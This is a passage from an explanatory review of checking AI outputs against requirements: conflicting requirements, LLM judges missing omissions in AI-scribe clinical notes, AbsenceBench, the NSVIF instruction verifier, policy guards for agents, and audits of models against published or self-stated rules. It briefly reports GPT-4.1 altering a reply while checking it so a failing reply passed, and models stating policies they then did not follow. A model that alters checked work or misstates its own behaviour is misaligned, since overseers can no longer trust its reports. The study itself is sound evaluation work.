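Any two of these rules can hold together. All three conflict unless the system sends the text message first, because the email required by the first rule triggers the third, which forbids the text message required by the second. The NLI model in the study missed such conflicts because it compared only two requirements at a time. ChatGPT found some of them because it had access to the whole list. The researchers suggest putting several requirements into one premise but didn't try it. Another option is to translate the whole set into logic for a solver, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does for a dialysis machine.

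The third kind requires engineering knowledge. For example, one requirement might specify standard nitrile rubber for a seal, and another might require the seal to stay flexible at -50 °C. The wording doesn't conflict, but an engineer knows that this rubber stiffens before it gets that cold. The correct label is therefore neutral for a layperson and contradiction for a specialist. The study doesn't show whether GPT-4o can judge such pairs as a specialist would.

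### Finding rare conflicts in a whole document

Fazelnia and colleagues reported far lower scores than the automotive study. They trained a RoBERTa model on pairs of requirements from six software projects and tested it on a seventh, repeating this for each project. Its F1 score for finding conflicts ranged from 0.22 to 0.55, while ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, scored between 0.09 and 0.30.

In 2024, the NLI model beat the chatbot, GPT-3.5, on all seven projects, but GPT-4o easily beat both NLI models in the automotive study. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-3.5. The 2024 comparison also favoured the NLI model because it had been trained on other projects' requirements.

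The low scores in 2024 probably also reflect how rare conflicts are. One project's 46 requirements form 1,035 pairs, of which only 13 conflict. The published rates imply that the NLI model found about six of the 13 and raised about three false alarms. In another project, it found about 16 of 20 conflicts but raised nearly 70 false alarms. In the automotive test, by contrast, a third of the pairs were contradictions.

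A checker that does well on a balanced set of pairs can still be unusable on a full set of requirements. The 2,497 automotive requirements form about 3.1 million pairs. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, engineers would review about 31,000 false alarms. Checking every group of three would take about 2.6 billion tests.

Searching for likely conflicts first and giving only those to a stronger checker can reduce the number of comparisons. Banerjee and Usbeck built a fast search model for this, but it isn't reliable enough yet. On sentences from Wikipedia revisions, most of which differed in a number, it ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for 40% of queries, compared with 1% for an ordinary similarity search.

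Their model also represents numbers by their form rather than their size. It treats 6 and 7 as conflicting as much as 6 and 90, so it could rank a harmless rounding difference as high as a serious mismatch. According to *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), the embedding models used in similarity searches are markedly better at questions about values over a threshold than under one. A similarity search might therefore find requirements that set a minimum pressure more reliably than those that set a maximum.

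## Clinical notes: why checkers miss what is absent

Unlike the restaurant descriptions and contracts, a clinical note usually comes without a list of facts to check for. Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. A common way to check the draft is to give an LLM judge the transcript and the note and ask it to find problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges notice when a note leaves something out.

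In three earlier audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, and they can be dangerous. For example, one of the study's test notes omits an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and a doctor who relies on that note might prescribe the drug.

Fox and his co-authors work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They have released the test notes, the prompts and most of the judges' answers, so outsiders can recompute the main results.

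### Making sure that a fact is missing

Testing whether a checker detects omissions requires notes that are known to lack a specific fact. Public collections pair recorded consultations with notes written by clinicians, and researchers often treat those notes as the right answer. Fox's team had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, and it found that every note had at least one discrepancy that could affect care. The averages were about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. The notes therefore can't be used as a complete list of what was said, though this doesn't show that the clinicians wrote bad notes, because the model's standard was strict and some of the notes are short summaries by design.

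The team therefore worked from the transcripts. They made most of the omission pairs like this:

1. A model read only the transcript and wrote a fact sheet of what a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each fact.
2. Three more model calls checked that the transcript supported the facts, that the facts mattered clinically and that nothing came from outside the transcript.
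3. A model corrected the clinician's note against the fact sheet, which gave a "clean" note.
4. A model found every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact, and a program deleted one or all of them.
5. Two models from different companies checked that the deletion had worked, that no other fact had gone with it and that the note still read naturally.

The team tested the first step with consultations they had written themselves, together with fact sheets. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on those sheets.

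Deleting a fact was harder than expected, because the clean notes stated 32% of their facts more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the final check, mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note had a visible gap. The team discarded these and graded the remaining omissions by what survived:

- **Complete removal** (150 pairs): the note has no trace of the fact.
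- **Fragment** (86 pairs): part of the deleted statement, or of the text next to it, is still there.
- **Restatement** (57 pairs): the note still states the whole fact somewhere else.

They also graded omissions by severity. An omission is critical if it could change the patient's care or create a safety risk, supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral if it has no likely consequence. When two models graded severity without written definitions, their agreement was 0.18, not far above chance. With definitions and examples, agreement between two graders from different companies reached 0.66, though on a different set of items. A requirement to "include everything important" therefore needs a definition of "important" before anyone can test it.

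The finished set has 500 pairs of notes, each with a flawed note and a clean version that differ by one error. The main results use 495 of these pairs. In 293 the flawed note omits something, and in the other 202 it adds or alters something.

### Two ways to score a judge

Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed note lower than its clean version, plus half the share of ties, so guessing gives 0.5. The best plain judge scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and tied in 41%, which gives 0.43 + 0.41/2 = 0.63.

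A clinic can't use this measure, because it has only one note and no flawless version to compare it with. The realistic test is single-note detection, in which the judge flags a note under a fixed rule, such as a score below 8, and the tester records the share of flawed notes flagged and the share of clean notes flagged. Both rates matter, since a judge that flags a third of all notes at random will catch a third of the omissions. Fox and colleagues call a judge usable if it flags clearly more flawed notes than clean ones and at most 10% of the clean ones.

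A judge can do well on pairs and badly on single notes. Suppose it scores one clean note 9 and its flawed twin 8, and another clean note 7 and its flawed twin 6. It has ordered both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates the clean notes from the flawed ones.

### Results on added and missing content

The team tested eight plain judges, which read the whole note and give one overall answer. All eight used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. They differed in what the prompt told them to check, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether the team used one answer or combined eight. The table shows four of them.

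| What the judge checks | Answer | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Score, once | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

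Across all eight judges, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four judges were told only to check that the transcript supported the note, so the lowest omission scores are unsurprising. The other four were also told to look for missing information, but still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. None was usable on single notes. The best-scoring judge flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

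Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same asymmetry. With two of the prompts, it scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. On single notes, though, its better version flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. Gemini can't run with reasoning fully off, which may have helped. So the finding that plain judges are useless on single notes applies to GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and a different model can do better.

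All 202 pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier round of construction, while most of the omissions were new, so the two groups may differ in more than the type of error. Leaving out the older omissions widened the best judge's gap slightly, from 0.31 to 0.33, but there are no new pairs with added or altered content to compare with the new omissions. The same judge scored 0.83 on MEDEC, a separate set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. This is lower than its 0.94 on the constructed additions and alterations but far above its score on omissions. No comparable outside test exists for the omissions.

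People may not share this weakness. Fox's team cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as wrong statements. The task was different, and Fox's team didn't test people on the notes from its own study, so the comparison is only suggestive.

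### AbsenceBench

Language models also miss absent text in a much simpler task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A short program could do this by comparing the two versions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 0.71, and GPT-4o averaged 0.42.

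Finding added lines was far easier than finding missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code, three models scored about 0.99 on the poems and at least 0.86 on the code. On removed lines, the same three averaged 0.46 for the poems and 0.32 for the code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models combine information from different parts of a text. At each position, the model draws most on the other positions it calculates to be most relevant. An inserted line occupies positions that the model can draw on, but a deleted line leaves none in the copy. To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. The table shows average F1 scores.

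| Model | Lines removed | Removed lines marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look and how many lines to find. Markers also wouldn't work as a remedy, since anyone who could put one in a clinical note would already know what was missing.

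All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The AbsenceBench web page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first, so it doesn't show how current models would do. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, which collects published scores, lists a method from May 2026 that reached 0.99 on poems and 1.00 on numbers with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.45 on code. The method apparently has the model write a program to compare the two versions. That can work when they share their wording, but a clinical note describes the consultation in different words.

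### Remedies that failed

If a judge misses omissions because there is nothing in the note to point at, asking the same question differently shouldn't help much. Fox's team tried asking it several ways with GPT-5.4.

Together, asking about completeness, using scores and combining eight answers raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63, but single-note detection remained unusable. Combining eight answers helped least, adding between 0.01 and 0.05 over a single answer, presumably because a judge that misses a gap once will often miss it again.

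The test of wording used a judge from Composo's own products. The judge's prompt included the instruction "omissions are NOT errors." Deleting this instruction reduced detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the clean notes, so the added instruction helped, but the false-alarm rate was still too high.

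They also used a prompt optimiser called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model propose a new version based on descriptions of the mistakes, and keeps versions that score better. In the main experiment, the optimiser selected prompts using 20 consultations, and the team then tested them on 47 others. The best new prompt for a plain judge raised paired discrimination by 7.3 points on the 20 consultations and 0.4 on the 47. Another, for a checker that looks up one fact at a time, raised it by 5.2 points on the 20 but lowered it by 2.3 on the 47. Anyone who tunes a checker automatically should therefore set aside some labelled outputs for a final test.

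The optimiser had tested every prompt with reasoning off. The prompt that won an earlier experiment required the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but without reasoning the judge had no space to work through these steps. With reasoning on, the same prompt was one of the two methods that worked.

### Replacing one open question with many closed ones

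The other working method, the team's own pipeline, follows the same procedure in separate steps:

1. **List:** A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. **Audit:** A second model removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or too trivial for a note, and grades the severity of the rest.
3. **Check:** A third model receives the note and the list, without the grades, and decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
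4. **Second look:** Another call searches the note again for the facts marked absent. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the passage that contains the fact.
5. **Decision:** The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The third step is an entailment test, with the note as the premise and each fact as a hypothesis. In a simpler version of the pipeline, a fact counts as present if the note states, paraphrases or "unambiguously" implies it, which is close to the ordinary reader's standard for entailment. Neutral and contradiction both count as absent. This is the omission half of the two-way test for restaurant descriptions, with transcript facts in place of the database record. Fox's team used GPT-5.4 for this step and didn't try an NLI model, which would be cheaper but might raise false alarms on facts that a note only implies.

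Giving the judge a list of facts helps, but asking for a verdict on each fact helps more. In tests on 131 omissions, a plain judge scored 0.57 on pairs. Adding the pipeline's list to its prompt, but still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.63, and adding a large reasoning budget as well raised it to 0.70. Asking for a separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact from a similar list gave 0.79.

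The way the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are detected. On average, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes an average, just as one invented sentence hardly changed a news summary's score. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average detected 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% from the same verdicts. The team thought of the rule after seeing these verdicts, which would normally be a reason to doubt it, but it did slightly better on the other pairs.

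The closed questions also explain an apparent conflict with the restaurant results, where checkers found omissions more easily than additions. Those checkers already had a list of facts to check. In the clinical study, the pipeline reverses the plain judges' pattern and scores 0.80 on omission pairs but only 0.66 on pairs with added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list. A tester using the pipeline needs a separate check for additions, with the transcript as the premise.

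### The two working methods compared

The table compares the pipeline with the single prompt that the optimiser wrote. The rates come from 293 notes with an omission and 112 clean notes.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
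| Cost per call or full check | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Basis of a flag | A named fact with its severity | A score below 10 |

At these rates, balanced accuracy is 61% for the pipeline and 65% for the single prompt, compared with 51% for the best plain scoring judge. Both methods improve on the judge but still miss most omissions.

The single prompt detected omissions in 25 consultations where the pipeline detected none, and the pipeline did so in seven where the prompt detected none, so the prompt's lead is unlikely to be chance. However, the price comparison is too favorable to the single prompt, because its 36.9% detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs, which would cost about 14 cents per note. Single runs detected 39% to 41% of the omissions but flagged between 6% and 10% of the clean notes.

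The single prompt also depends on a fragile threshold. Flagging every score below 10 works only because the model gave more than 90% of the clean notes a perfect score. A slightly stricter rule for flagging cuts false alarms to 0.9%, but detection drops to 14.3%. The pipeline's flags are more useful to the person who reviews them. "The clindamycin allergy is missing" takes seconds to check, while a score of 9 means rereading the note against the transcript. In the single prompt, the model is also asked to list what is missing, but the comparison uses only the score.

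Fox, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed. He didn't know which verdict came from which method, and he agreed with the pipeline every time. This is encouraging, but the sample is only ten notes, and Fox helped design one of the methods.

### The list sets the ceiling

A checker of this kind can't flag a fact that isn't on its list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows that models can do badly when they have to think of the missing items themselves. Three Qwen2.5 models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with two wrong entries added and some with two correct ones removed. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries. The two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the removed entries. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already correct.

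A transcript makes the task easier because it contains the facts missing from the note. The model that wrote the pipeline's lists also wrote the fact sheets, where it recovered over 99% of the facts in the team's own consultations. So most of the omissions the pipeline missed in this study were probably lost at the grading or checking steps, not because its lists were incomplete.

A longer list of facts can cause more false alarms. A simple version with about 62 unaudited facts per consultation flagged nearly 99% of the clean notes, because no normal note contains everything that was said. When both critical and supporting facts could trigger a flag, the pipeline detected 59% of the omissions but also flagged 36% of the clean notes.

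The severity grades are uncertain as well. Without seeing the model's grades, Fox graded ten of the facts that had triggered flags and called only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, he accepted six, and he thought all ten mattered at least somewhat. One of the pipeline's false alarms was about a patient's age, 74, which is in the transcript but not in the clean note. That flag is a mistake only if the clinic doesn't require the age.

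A clinic can settle such questions by writing the list itself. If the requirement is "record allergies, current medicines with doses, and the reason for any referral", the tester can use the transcript to turn each item into hypotheses, without a model deciding what is important. If the requirement is "include everything clinically relevant", the model's choices about what is relevant become part of the requirement, so someone should read a sample of its lists before trusting the verdicts.

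### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both methods fail when a note is missing the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. In one example, the examination section no longer records an important finding, but the doctor's impression still refers to it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same rate as for clean notes.

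A verdict of "present" is correct here by the definition of entailment, because the note as a whole still supports the fact. The note is arguably not deficient. In 55 of 61 such pairs, though, including a few outside the main test, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. A doctor who looks only at the examination section would miss it.

The hypothesis leaves out part of the requirement. If a finding has to appear in the examination section, the tester can use that section alone as the premise, so the reference in the impression no longer counts. Fox and colleagues suggest a similar approach, scoring notes section by section, but they haven't tested it.

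### Results on notes from commercial scribes

Each test note has one planted error, but real notes can have many, so the team also ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no error in the other 174.

With the original thresholds, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes are less complete throughout than the test notes, and the pipeline found an average of 2.0 absent facts in each, compared with 1.1 in each test note. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be omissions that the panel missed.

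When only scores below 8 were flagged, the single prompt had a 32.2% detection rate and a 5.2% false-alarm rate, but the team chose that threshold using the same notes. At the original threshold, the prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% depending on the scribe. A clinic would need to set the threshold using notes from the scribe product it uses, and probably reset it after each update.

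The pipeline was better at explaining omissions than at detecting them with its thresholds. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of these it named a fact that matched the panel's finding. The team measured the match by shared words, so the figure of 34 is approximate.

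## Instruction-following: one check for each constraint

Prompts often set several requirements at once, such as a topic, a word limit and a list of terms to avoid. A judge that gives one verdict on the whole reply can miss a single broken requirement. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) present NSVIF, a system that checks each requirement, which they call a constraint, separately, much as the best clinical checkers looked for one fact at a time.

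Language models often meet most of their constraints but not all. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with up to 12 constraints and checked every reply with code. With eight constraints, the replies met any given one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. With seven or more constraints, the strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all of them in fewer than half of its replies. Many of the constraints were awkward, such as avoiding a particular letter, so ordinary prompts probably cause fewer failures.

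### How NSVIF works

NSVIF receives a prompt and the reply to it, and checks them in four steps:

1. **Extract:** A language model lists the constraints, summarises each in a sentence and writes a logical formula that shows how they combine.
2. **Sort:** The model decides whether each constraint is countable or semantic. Countable constraints, which the paper calls logic constraints, are ones that a program can check exactly, such as length, keywords and format. Semantic constraints concern things like topic and tone.
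3. **Check:** For each countable constraint, the model writes a short Python program, which the system runs on the reply. For each semantic constraint, the model writes a short prompt that asks a language model whether the reply meets it.
4. **Combine:** The logic solver Z3 applies the formula to the answers. NSVIF returns a pass or a fail, with an explanation that names any constraint the reply broke.

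If a program crashes, the model can try to repair it three times. After that, a language model judges the constraint directly.

By the last step, NSVIF has a yes or no for every constraint, so the solver only has to combine these answers using "and", "or" and "if". A few lines of code could do the same. A solver is more useful when some facts are unknown or when someone wants to compare rules with each other, which requires fully translating the rules into logic.

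### An instruction with an "if" and an "or"

Suppose a shop gives its chatbot this instruction: "Use at most 60 words. If the customer is complaining, apologise. End with our returns link or our phone number." A customer writes, "My coat arrived with a torn sleeve, and I'm fed up." The chatbot replies, "We can send you a new coat or refund you. Please call us on 020 7946 0018."

| Symbol | Constraint or condition | Checker | Answer |
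|---|---|---|---|
| L | The reply has at most 60 words | Code | True |
| C | The customer is complaining | Language model | True |
| A | The reply apologises | Language model | False |
| R | The reply ends with the returns link | Code | False |
| P | The reply ends with the phone number | Code | True |

The formula is L ∧ (C → A) ∧ (R ∨ P), where ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". L is true. R ∨ P is also true, because the phone number is enough. But C → A is false, since the customer is complaining and the reply doesn't apologise. The whole formula is false, so the reply fails.

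If the customer had only asked for the phone number, C would be false and C → A would be true, so the same reply would pass. Counting such conversations as compliance would inflate the reported rate, as in the ambulance example.

### Which constraints an NLI model can test

An entailment test compares meanings, so it should give the same label to two replies that mean the same thing. "Refunds end after 30 days" and "After thirty days, we no longer give refunds" state the same limit, but they differ in length and first word, and only one contains a digit. A test that depends on meaning alone can't check a rule about length, first words or digits.

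| Constraint | What it depends on | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|
| At most 60 words | Length | Code |
| Contains the word "sprint" | Exact wording | Code |
| Every section has a heading | Format | Code |
| States that refunds end after 30 days | Meaning | NLI model or LLM judge |
| Is about project management | Meaning | NLI model or LLM judge |
| Sounds friendly | Meaning and wording | LLM judge |
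| Apologises before giving the refund limit | Meaning and order | NLI model, then code |

For the last constraint, the NLI model can test each sentence of the reply to find the apology and the refund limit, and code can then compare their positions. Tone is a borderline case, because "No" and "I'm afraid not" give the same answer in different tones.

Language models process wording as well as meaning, so an LLM judge can try to check the countable constraints. But Su and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 estimate the number of words in a reply instead of counting them. An estimate may be good enough to tell 60 words from 200, but not 60 from 61.

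Some seemingly countable constraints can't be checked by matching words alone. For "Don't mention our competitors", a search for competitors' names would miss a reply that recommends "the shop across the road". The tester has to decide whether the requirement is about particular words or about a subject.

### Results on VIFBench

To test NSVIF, Su and colleagues built VIFBench, a set of 820 prompts for English writing tasks, each with one reply. Each prompt contains two to ten constraints, always including a topic. The others include tone, total length, words per sentence, keywords and headings. The labels show whether the reply follows the whole prompt and, if not, which constraints it breaks. By these labels, 391 replies follow the whole prompt and 429 do not.

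GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. To get a bad reply, the researchers usually left one countable constraint out of the prompt, so that GPT-4.1 would probably break it. Programs checked the countable constraints, and the researchers read a tenth of the replies to check topic and tone.

The table compares NSVIF with several LLM judges, all using GPT-4.1. The rates follow from the published error counts.

| Checker | Good replies passed | Bad replies caught | Balanced accuracy |
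|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 99.5% | 19.1% | 59% |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 55.8% | 90.4% | 73% |
| Judge with three roles that debate | 84.7% | 72.7% | 79% |
| NSVIF without code checks | 87.5% | 81.1% | 84% |
| NSVIF | 95.4% | 94.6% | 95% |

The plain judge passed almost everything. It wrote only about seven tokens per case, too few to go through the constraints or count words. The two improved judges, which list the constraints and work through them, are a fairer comparison. Separate checks raised balanced accuracy from 79% to 84% even without code, and code raised it to 95%. Accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of constraints rose from two to ten.

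However, the benchmark favours checks done in code, because nearly all the bad replies break a countable constraint and programs labelled those replies. It is a weak test of how well NSVIF would catch a reply with the wrong tone. It also barely tests the formulas, because its prompts list constraints that must all hold, with no "if" or "or".

The gain also depends on the model. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, NSVIF's F1 score was 0.84 and the plain judge's was 0.77, a much smaller gap than with GPT-4.1. With the small model GPT-4o mini, NSVIF scored only 0.37, while the judge scored 0.67. GPT-4o mini put at least one constraint in the wrong class in 508 of the 820 cases. To check for the topic of education, for example, it wrote a program that looked for the word "education".

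When NSVIF had to write new programs for every prompt, it used about 159,000 input tokens per case with GPT-4.1, compared with 1,000 for the plain judge and 1,500 for NSVIF without code. A company whose requirements stay the same could avoid most of this token use by generating the programs once, having someone check them and reusing them for every reply.

Most of NSVIF's remaining errors come from the language model rather than the logic. NSVIF passed 23 bad replies, all because GPT-4.1 retyped the reply when it ran the checking program and changed it so that it met the constraint. Giving the program the original text directly should prevent this. NSVIF also rejected 18 good replies, 12 of them because the language model misjudged a semantic constraint.

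Knowing which constraint failed can help a model correct its reply. In an experiment with nine prompts that GPT-4.1 had failed, it produced a passing reply to every prompt in fewer than five rounds when given NSVIF's explanations. When it was told only that its reply had failed, it still hadn't passed three of the nine after 15 rounds. NSVIF also checked whether the replies passed, so the experiment doesn't show that the final replies were free of errors.

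### Constraints lost or invented during extraction

If a prompt sets three constraints and the model extracts only two, a reply can pass even if it breaks the third. The formula joins the constraints with "and", so removing one makes it easier to satisfy. The explanation then lists two constraints, both met, with no sign of a third. An invented constraint can instead make a good reply fail, but someone who reads the explanation will see a demand that the prompt never made.

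When the model loses only part of an "or" or an "if", the checks can fail text that meets the original requirement. In the shop example, losing the phone number would leave the returns link as the only acceptable ending, so the good ending in the chatbot's reply would fail. Losing the condition about complaints would require an apology in every reply. Losing the word limit, or the whole rule about apologies, would instead create false passes.

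With GPT-4.1, only one of NSVIF's errors came from extraction, when a good reply failed because of an invented constraint. But VIFBench makes extraction easy, because each constraint has its own sentence with a standard opening such as "Please write in this topic". Even so, GPT-4o mini found every constraint in only 734 of the 820 prompts. Longer prompts also give a model more chances to miss a constraint.

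A tester can reduce the risk by running the omission test from the restaurant case. The extracted list is the premise, and the prompt's requirements, rewritten as statements, are the hypotheses. If the set of requirements is fixed, a person can read the list once instead.

### Three ways to check a company policy

Company policies are longer than most prompts, with more conditions and exceptions. Three systems from 2026 divide them in different ways. *PolicyGuard*, by Kang, Yu and Hwang, checks customer-service agents before they act, and is unrelated to the contract checker of the same name. *ADAGUARD*, by Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, describes a model developed at the bank Capital One that screens users' messages. *SCOPE*, by Mazza and Levi, turns a policy into a program that sends narrow questions to small models. The accuracy figures in the table come from different tests, so they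 can't be used to rank the systems.

| | PolicyGuard | AdaGuard | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it splits | The policy, into a checklist for each type of action | Nothing within a policy, but it judges each policy separately | The policy, into narrow questions and exact calculations |
| What judges each part | One LLM call for the whole checklist | One small trained model, with reasoning only on hard policies | Small models for the questions, code for the rest |
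| Accuracy | 58% of airline tasks right in all four attempts, up from 46% (GPT-5.4) | F1 of 0.88 on policies new to the model | 0.78 to 0.87 on four tasks (GPT-5.4 nano) |
| Cost | One extra call for each booking or other change | 7.5 seconds per message | A search with a strong model once, then only small-model calls |

PolicyGuard checks an agent's action when it is about to change something, for example by cancelling a flight. The checking model reads the policy, the checklist and the conversation, and marks each requirement as met or not met. It then either allows the action, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. This raised the number of airline tasks that succeeded in all four attempts by three to six out of 50 compared with the agents alone, depending on the agent. The gain was only one task out of 114 in each of the retail and telecom tests.

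The conversation was essential. For instance, the booking command doesn't show whether the customer has confirmed the booking. When the researchers removed the conversation from a version that used only the policy text, all 104 attempts at tasks that required a legitimate change failed.

Removing the policy text and keeping only the checklist also hurt performance. The checker blocked 60% of attempted actions instead of 44%, and the success rate on tasks that needed a legitimate change fell from 44% to 29%. The full policy helps the checker recognise when a checklist item doesn't apply, so this looks like the effect of losing a condition during extraction. But the version without the policy also had a stricter rule, under which any unmet item forced a block, and this could explain some or all of the difference.

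AdaGuard predicts how hard each policy is to apply to a message and writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones. On new policies, this achieved the same F1 score as reasoning about every policy and cut the time per message from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds. Without any reasoning, it scored 0.87 in 2.6 seconds. But Gemma 4 26B, a larger general model without the special training, scored 0.89 in 3.9 seconds, so AdaGuard's main advantage is its small size.

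SCOPE is the closest of the three to NSVIF. One of its test policies requires a support agent to escalate a conversation when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A small model can judge whether two messages contain the same request, while code counts the repeats. On this task, SCOPE raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano from 56% to 82%.

SCOPE has Claude Opus 4.8 write a program, run it on labelled examples and revise it. Claude also invents cases where the program and the policy are likely to disagree, which can reveal a clause that the program has lost. Removing this step lowered accuracy by four to six points on three of the four tasks. Claude also labels the invented cases, so the step depends on Claude reading the policy correctly.

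Splitting a policy helps weak models most. On one task, the search with Gemini 3.5 Flash ended with a single question, because dividing the policy didn't help. SCOPE's programs also worked unchanged on other models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they averaged 0.86 over the four tasks, close to the 0.885 that GPT-5.5 scored by reasoning about each policy as a whole.

The split version was more consistent too. When Mazza and Levi ran one task five times, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of cases, while two cheaper models running the SCOPE program did so on 5% to 7%.

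### Audits against published and self-stated rules

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and researchers have begun to test models against them in the same way. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts for each, and kept 20 prompts per statement. Judges then decided whether each reply followed the statement, with examples of good and bad replies to guide them.

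In the main test, each company's model both wrote and judged the replies. By this measure, Anthropic's model followed its company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so these figures don't show how often the models break their rules in ordinary use. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

The number of checks depends on how finely the auditor splits the document. SpecEval used 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, while Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda divided it into 197 testable parts for *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*. Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced OpenAI's own test suite in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

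In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested four models against rules the models had stated themselves. Mittal asked each model to describe its policy on 45 categories of harmful request, then gave it prompts from those categories in fresh conversations. The reasoning model o4-mini followed its stated policy 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 55%, DeepSeek-V3.1 29% and Llama 3.3 25%. The o4-mini score excludes 13 categories for which the model gave no usable policy. All four models stated the same type of rule, such as refusing without exception, for only five of the 45 categories.

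Some contradictions were clear, as when DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing and then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. But the low scores may come partly from using code to judge meaning. A program looked for 48 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot," and passed only mixed cases to a language model. The phrases quoted in the paper are all English, but some of the prompts were in other languages, so a refusal in Chinese might have counted as compliance.

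### A vague rule: "prevent imminent harm"

SpecEval also shows how much the wording of a rule matters. Ahmed and colleagues found it easy to judge OpenAI's rule that a refusal should typically be one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. They had much more trouble with a rule about preventing imminent harm, which requires the assistant to act when it notices a dangerous situation, but also to disclaim expertise, give only generic advice and avoid being prescriptive.

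In one test, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges ruled that they all broke the rule. Splitting the rule into constraints shows why. The second reply in the table is invented for comparison.

| Constraint | Reply with CPR instructions | Reply with a disclaimer and general safety tips |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to prevent the harm | Yes | Hardly |
| Disclaims expertise | No | Yes |
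| Gives only generic advice | Arguably not | Yes |
| Avoids being prescriptive | No | Yes |

If the reply has to meet every constraint, the CPR instructions fail, even though they could save a life. The safety tips do better on three of the four constraints and might pass if the judge is lenient about the first. Separate checks would report this result accurately, but the problem is the rule that a reply must meet every constraint. NSVIF's formulas have the same limitation because they treat every constraint as equally binding.

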